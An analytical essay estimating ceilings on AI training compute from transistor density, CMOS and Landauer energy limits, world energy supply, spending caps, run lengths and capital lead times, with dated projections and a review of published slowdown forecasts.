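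Transistor density is less closely tied to cost than it used to be. For decades, transistors got cheaper as they shrank, but industry figures that Asterisk reproduces show the cost per transistor falling only until 2011. Price-performance has kept improving without cheaper transistors. Epoch AI measures a chip's performance by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself count as progress. On this measure, Nvidia's two Blackwell products gave 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 in late 2025, although all three use closely related versions of the same TSMC process.

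We can roughly estimate the most that a density ceiling would slow growth in training compute. Average performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Even if density accounted for all of that improvement and the improvement stopped, growth in training compute would fall from 5 to about 3.4 times a year, provided that spending and run lengths kept growing as before.

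A company that can no longer count on cheaper computation may decide that the next tenfold increase in compute isn't worth ten times the money, and growth in training compute would then slow further. Alternatively, a rival's spending may force the company to make up for slower chips with a larger budget. The physics of transistors doesn't determine which of these would happen.

### A fixed budget

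The argument does much better in a world where the other factors have run out. Suppose spending on AI chips has stopped growing, whether because investors balk or for some other reason, and training runs are as long as companies will tolerate. Then

training compute = hardware budget × FLOP/s per dollar × share of peak achieved × training time

and only the second factor can still rise by much. At the recent 49% a year, training compute would grow by 0.58 doublings a year instead of 2.32, or at a quarter of the present pace.

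Some of that growth would still be unrelated to density. When a company stops raising its annual spending on chips, its stock keeps growing until it has retired the chips it bought when it spent less. If it keeps chips for four years and its spending had been tripling annually, its stock would grow to 2.7 times its size when spending levelled off, even if chips never improved.

Profit margins could also shrink. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, partly because Google pays only what its suppliers charge, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Competition could lower the prices those customers pay by some of that difference.

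Each of these gains can happen only once or a few times. Once companies have cut margins, reduced numerical precision as far as models allow and replaced the old chips, growth has to come from putting more transistors on the same silicon. The number of density doublings left then caps training compute. At the pace of imec's roadmap, growth would slow to about 10% a year.

How tight the cap is depends on what has stopped growing. If the number and size of chips have stopped growing, each doubling of density doubles computation, so computation can still grow by a factor of 3.2 on imec's plan or about 100 at the top of Veedrac's range.

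If the electricity supply has stopped growing, density helps much less. Heat per square millimetre now rises by about 40% with each doubling of density, so each doubling cuts the energy per transistor by a factor of only about 1.4. A data centre on a fixed supply can do only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic, which is half a doubling for each doubling of density. Stacking layers saves very little energy, so it adds almost nothing. imec's plan would increase arithmetic by at most a factor of 1.8. Veedrac's hundredfold gain, which consists of a factor of 20 from shrinking and 5 from stacking, would increase it by a factor of about 4.5.

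On a fixed budget, the effect of higher density on training compute depends on the price of a wafer. Press reports of TSMC's prices imply that each transistor costs more in its newest process than in the last. If further doublings of density also raise the cost per transistor, they won't increase training compute unless the new transistors are faster or more efficient.

In each of these cases, the cap is a multiple of the level training compute has reached when the other factors stop raising it, and that level may be far above today's. Each additional year of fivefold growth before then raises the cap by up to 2.3 doublings, more than all the density gains imec expects by 2038.

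## Which limits do bound training compute, and how soon

A product has a ceiling only if every factor in it has one, and nobody can calculate a ceiling for some of the six factors in the last section. No law fixes how many chips the world could build, for example. But there are two other ways to write training compute, each with only two factors:

training compute = FLOP per joule × joules

training compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars

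Both hold by definition, and they still apply when a developer gets around a density limit in the usual ways, because using more chips, larger chips or more weeks of training takes more energy and money. If computation per joule and the supply of joules are both limited, training compute is too.

### Computation per joule

At full speed, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second on 700 watts. A watt is a joule per second, so that is about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

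*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how far this figure could rise. Practically all processors today use CMOS technology. The paper's definition of CMOS covers digital chips that represent data as electric charge and lose the energy of that charge as heat at almost every switch. It excludes optical links, analog circuits and carbon nanotubes, so a breakthrough in one of those could beat the estimated limit.

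In their model, an operation uses energy in two ways, by switching transistors and by charging the wires between them:

E = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

Q is the energy per switch, and N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation. Each switch charges at least one wire, so N also stands for the number of wires charged. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average length of wire charged, and V is the voltage.

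| Quantity | Range at the limit | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Thermal minimum, raised for reliability |
| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | Smallest known multiplier, plus overhead |
| Capacitance per metre (C) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the gate pitch |
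| Voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Circuit studies and an industry roadmap |

The range for N starts from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers using about 300 transistors. Typically a tenth of them switch at each step, which gives 30. Real chips need far more. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve that kind of arithmetic, the overhead is tenfold. Ho and colleagues allow for that much overhead at the upper end of their range.

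The energy spent on wires scales with the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts reduces that energy by a factor of 36. In theory transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, but an "on" transistor would then carry only about four times as much current as an "off" one, and Ho and colleagues doubt that complex circuits could work with so small a difference.

Transistor density affects the estimate through wire length. The low end of the wire-length range assumes gates 2.5 nanometres apart and the high end assumes 38, while imec's roadmap still has them 39 nanometres apart in 2038. If that roadmap is a guide to what engineers can do, the estimate should use a wire length at the high, pessimistic end.

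The model leaves out leakage. Eighty billion of the older, flat transistors would have leaked about 520 watts, but the upright-fin transistors that replaced them leak thousands of times less.

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from these ranges, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. A 16-bit operation takes about sixteen times as much energy as a 4-bit one, because its multiplier is about sixteen times as large, so the limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. That is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.6 doublings, with a range of 5.3 to 10 doublings within one standard deviation. If chips keep improving by 40% a year, as leading AI chips have, they will reach the central estimate around 2038.

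Ho and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme energy figure, assuming that a single year-long training run consumed all the primary energy humanity used in 2021, about 5 × 10²⁰ joules. (Primary energy counts fuel before power stations turn it into electricity.) Multiplying this by the FLOP per joule gives about 10³⁵ FLOP, or 200 million times Grok 4's training compute.

A real run would get about a fifth as much compute from the same energy. Runs reach perhaps half of their chips' peak speed, and Epoch AI puts the peak power demand of an H100 at 1,700 watts instead of 700 once servers, networking and cooling are included.

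### Landauer's limit

The CMOS limit belongs to one technology. A more general limit comes from thermodynamics, and the physicist Rolf Landauer published it in 1961.

Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has fallen by k·ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, that takes an amount of heat equal to

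kT·ln 2

Erasing a bit at 20 °C takes at least 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016). Cooling the chip to the temperature of liquid nitrogen lowers this minimum by less than a factor of five.

Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. The gate loses the information about which pair it was, and that loss releases at least a minimum amount of heat.

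Calculating a limit in FLOP per joule requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) considers 8-bit arithmetic, where an operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one and so erases eight bits. It rounds this up to ten to account for intermediate steps. The resulting limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, compared with roughly 10¹³ today, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, or 21.5 doublings.

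This count is quite uncertain. Demaine and colleagues considered two extremes for a server chip of the time. They found that, at the historical rate of improvement, the chip would reach Landauer's limit in less than 18 years if every transistor erases a bit in each computation, and in up to 59 years if a 64-bit computation erases only 64 bits.

At the same precision, Forethought's limit is about 25,000 times the CMOS estimate. Much of the gap comes from wires and control circuits, and some comes from the need for reliability, because a switch that used only the thermal minimum energy would flip at random far too often.

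Reversible computing is the one known exception to Landauer's limit. The limit applies to erasing information, and a reversible computation erases none because its inputs can be worked out from its outputs. For example, the Toffoli gate leaves two bits unchanged and flips a third only if the first two are both 1, so applying the gate again restores the original bits. According to Demaine and colleagues, known physics sets no minimum energy for reversible computing.

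A reversible computer has to keep the information that an ordinary one throws away. The general methods for making a program reversible need much more memory or much more time, and once the memory is full, the machine has to erase something. The circuits must also recover the energy in each switch instead of losing it as heat, so they would need a substantial redesign. Ho and colleagues leave such designs out of their estimate. A ceiling based on Landauer's limit therefore assumes that nobody makes reversible chips practical.

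### From levels to dates

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If training compute grew fivefold a year from there, it would reach 10³⁵ FLOP in about 12 years (ln(2 × 10⁸)/ln 5), in 2037. If it grew fourfold or sixfold a year, the ends of Epoch AI's interval, it would reach that level in 2039 or 2036, respectively.

Forethought also estimated how far the supply of energy for AI could grow. AI chips use perhaps 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Forethought rounds the combined increase to five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output would add nine more. Forethought calls this research rough and has limited confidence in it, but rough figures are enough here. The table's figures assume that one training run uses the entire supply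 in each case.

| Efficiency | Energy for one run | Ceiling (FLOP) | Reached at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS limit | World's primary energy in 2021 | 10³⁵ | 2037 |
| Landauer's limit | The same | 1.5 × 10⁴⁰ | 2044 |
| Landauer's limit | 3,000 times more (solar power on Earth) | 4.5 × 10⁴³ | 2049 |
| Landauer's limit | A billion times more again (the whole sun) | 4.5 × 10⁵² | 2062 |

The highest ceiling is more than 10¹⁷ times the lowest, but fivefold annual growth would reach it only 25 years later. Extending the present trend to 2045 therefore assumes reversible computers or an energy supply larger than today's. A hundredfold error in the CMOS limit would change the date of reaching it by at most three years.

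A second calculation compares the energy used by the largest training run with the world's energy use, so it doesn't depend on any estimate of the physical limits. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which at 1,700 watts per chip comes to about 420 gigawatt-hours, or 1.5 × 10¹⁵ joules. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, the energy for the largest run grows about 3.6-fold a year. It would reach 1% of the world's primary energy use in late 2031 and match all of it in 2035. Spread over a year, that 1% is about 160 gigawatts, a third of average US electricity generation in 2023.

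### Computation per dollar

The best-known ceiling on price-performance comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when developers could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100, after growing by six orders of magnitude.

The number seems to be mostly a judgement. It is half the number of orders of magnitude that computing gained between the 1960s and the 2020s. Cotra also listed sources for a 144-fold improvement over roughly the first twenty years: a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, a factor of 6 from chips designed for AI, and three factors of 2. Two of those come from chip companies spreading their costs over longer periods as progress slows, and the third comes from mass production and specialisation. Together these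 sources account for only 2.2 of the 6 orders of magnitude, leaving 3.8 unexplained. Cotra called the hardware forecast probably the least informed part of her model.

The energy limit offers a check on Cotra's figure of six orders of magnitude. American industry pays around 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a dollar buys 36 million joules. At the CMOS limit, that is enough for about 10²² 16-bit operations, even if the chips are free. An H100 bought for $34,000 and run at half its peak speed for three years does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. FLOP per dollar could therefore grow by a factor of about 7,000, or just under four orders of magnitude. The gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks, because Cotra counted from 2020, before the H100, and 4-bit arithmetic could add another factor of 16. Still, six orders of magnitude would probably require cheaper energy or something better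 than CMOS.

Electricity has so far added little to the cost of compute. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that powering an H100 for five years cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. That share rises as chips get cheaper relative to the work they do.

Cotra capped the other factor, spending on one training run, at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about half a percent of American GDP for around four years, and she expected AI to be worth more than either. One percent of American GDP is now around $300 billion.

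Training spending reaches this cap long before price-performance reaches any ceiling. Grok 4's chip time cost about $320 million, assuming $34,000 per chip spread over three years, and the cap is roughly 940 times that. If compute grows fivefold a year and FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the cost of the largest run rises 3.8-fold a year and reaches the cap in the second half of 2030. If price-performance instead grows at the recent 49% a year, the cost reaches the cap in early 2031. Including networks, buildings and electricity might double the cost, which would bring either date forward by about half a year.

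### What Epoch AI expected by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, given what suppliers could plausibly build. It estimated the largest training run each constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
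| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Together, the constraints allowed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the same size that fourfold annual growth would reach. Starting from Grok 4, fivefold annual growth would reach that size in early 2029.

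Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint to bind. It extrapolated from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But by 2030 Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve power use, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed would therefore rise only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts. All American data centres together used about 20 gigawatts on average at the time.

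Companies can buy more power if they plan ahead. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and Epoch AI estimated that in 2030 power would cost only 40% as much as the chips. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and a new power station in the United States waited about five years for a grid connection.

Chip production was limited more by making stacked memory and packaging it with the processor than by the earlier step of printing transistors. The H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's printing capacity for that generation.

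The data constraint is the most uncertain. A common rule for training language models is to use 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training compute in FLOP is then 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens. The indexed web has about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video extend the supply, and text written by AI models might extend it indefinitely, though this would take more compute.

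The limit in the last row exists because a model learns from batches of data one after another. Each batch takes a minimum time because signals have to pass between chips, so only a limited number of batches fit into a run.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports several of the study's assumptions. The study projected that the number of AI chips made would grow by 30 to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, so each year's chips would provide 1.9 to 2.9 times as much computing power as the previous year's. Epoch AI more recently estimated annual growth of 2.5 times for the chips sold each quarter. Efficiency has improved by 40% a year, faster than the 28% in the study, and the big laboratories have already adopted the 8-bit training it expected by 2030. Memory also seems to have become as scarce as the study warned, since some supercomputer builders couldn't get enough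 of it in 2026.

The runs themselves are harder to check. The largest models of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from there gives around 2 × 10²⁶ for mid-2025, and Grok 4 was well above that. The same trend gives about 10²⁷ for November 2026, which no known run has reached.

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year for long if the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold. The difference has to come from longer training runs and from giving one model a larger share of the world's chips, and neither can increase indefinitely.

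### How long a run can last

A developer who starts training now has to use today's chips and methods, while one who waits gets better ones. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g, and the model has to be ready by a fixed date, a run of length L achieves a result proportional to

L·e^(−gL)

Longer runs do more work, but they lock in older technology. The expression is greatest at L = 1/g.

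*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms make training compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. Price-performance also rises 49% a year, so g is 1.65 per year and the best run length is a little over seven months. If algorithms stopped improving, the best length would be two and a half years. The formula is too strict, because developers can change some methods mid-run, but the seven-month result fits Epoch AI's assumption that runs last two to nine months and its doubt that any will exceed a year.

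The length of training runs has grown about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that took 100 days in 2025 would take seven months by mid-2027 and a full year by mid-2028. If run length then stopped growing and the other factors kept their pace, training compute would grow 3.3-fold a year instead of fivefold.

Alternatively, developers could keep up fivefold growth by adding chips faster, but then their power needs would grow faster too. A run on 100,000 H100s draws about 170 megawatts. If efficiency improves by 40% each year and run lengths stop growing in mid-2028, the largest run would need 5 gigawatts in early 2029 and 45 gigawatts in late 2030. Those figures are the upper ends of Epoch AI's two power ranges for 2030.

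### Capital and building time

Companies need the money years before they get the chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* lists how long they wait at each scale of investment.

| A laboratory's investment in compute | What it has to do | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 0.5 |
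| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 |
| $10 to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year. Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once when they can't predict the returns, so they proceed in steps and check the results of each before paying for the next. A longer wait at each step slows the whole sequence.

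OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Allowing for the longer waits, Epoch AI puts it around 2035. Adding one year of delay for each tenfold increase, counted only once, would explain less than two of those five extra years, so the later date depends on delays accumulating from step to step. The length of the delay is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch AI uses eight months per tenfold increase as its central figure and considers four plausible, and it notes that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

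The lead times apply to a company's total stock of chips. According to the article's estimate, training runs could still grow fivefold a year for one or two more years if laboratories gave them a larger share of that stock. Counting from 2025, that period ends in 2026 or 2027. Companies can also choose to stop growth, as they did for a time in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic said they had paused some of their training over safety concerns, and no growth curve shows such a decision in advance.

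### Forecasts of a slowdown

In the early 2020s CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that growth in training compute could not continue for long and that a slowdown "may have already begun". It was describing a 600,000-fold rise between 2012 and 2020, or 5.3-fold a year. Training compute for frontier language models has since grown at nearly the same rate. CSET's reasons included the cost of training and the limited supply of AI chips, which current forecasts also rely on.

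In 2018 Ryan Carey estimated that spending could keep up with the trend for another 3.5 to 10 years, again assuming a cap of 1% of American GDP. The early end of that range has passed, and the late end is 2028.

In February 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". His forecast is more about AI progress than the amount of training compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers, had room to grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as the basic training that comes first. Developers could then afford perhaps another tenfold increase. At fivefold growth a year, the combined hundredfold increase would take less than three years.

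In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. This is close to the fixed-budget case, in which growth slows to a quarter of its earlier pace. Scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

Whitfill and colleagues tried to work out what a slowdown would do to AI abilities. They used OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute, which follows the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In their model, METR's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Since horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, it follows that

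growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

with c constant. If growth in compute halves, growth in the horizon halves too. AI models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models reach that level later, so more of the climb falls in the slow period.

If c is constant, models that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when horizon and compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. They don't consider the result decisive.

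The model also assumes that the supply of compute, not researchers, limits progress in algorithms. It therefore rules out AI systems doing enough of the research to speed up progress without more chips. The spending projection is a company's plan from 2025, which its managers can revise up or down.
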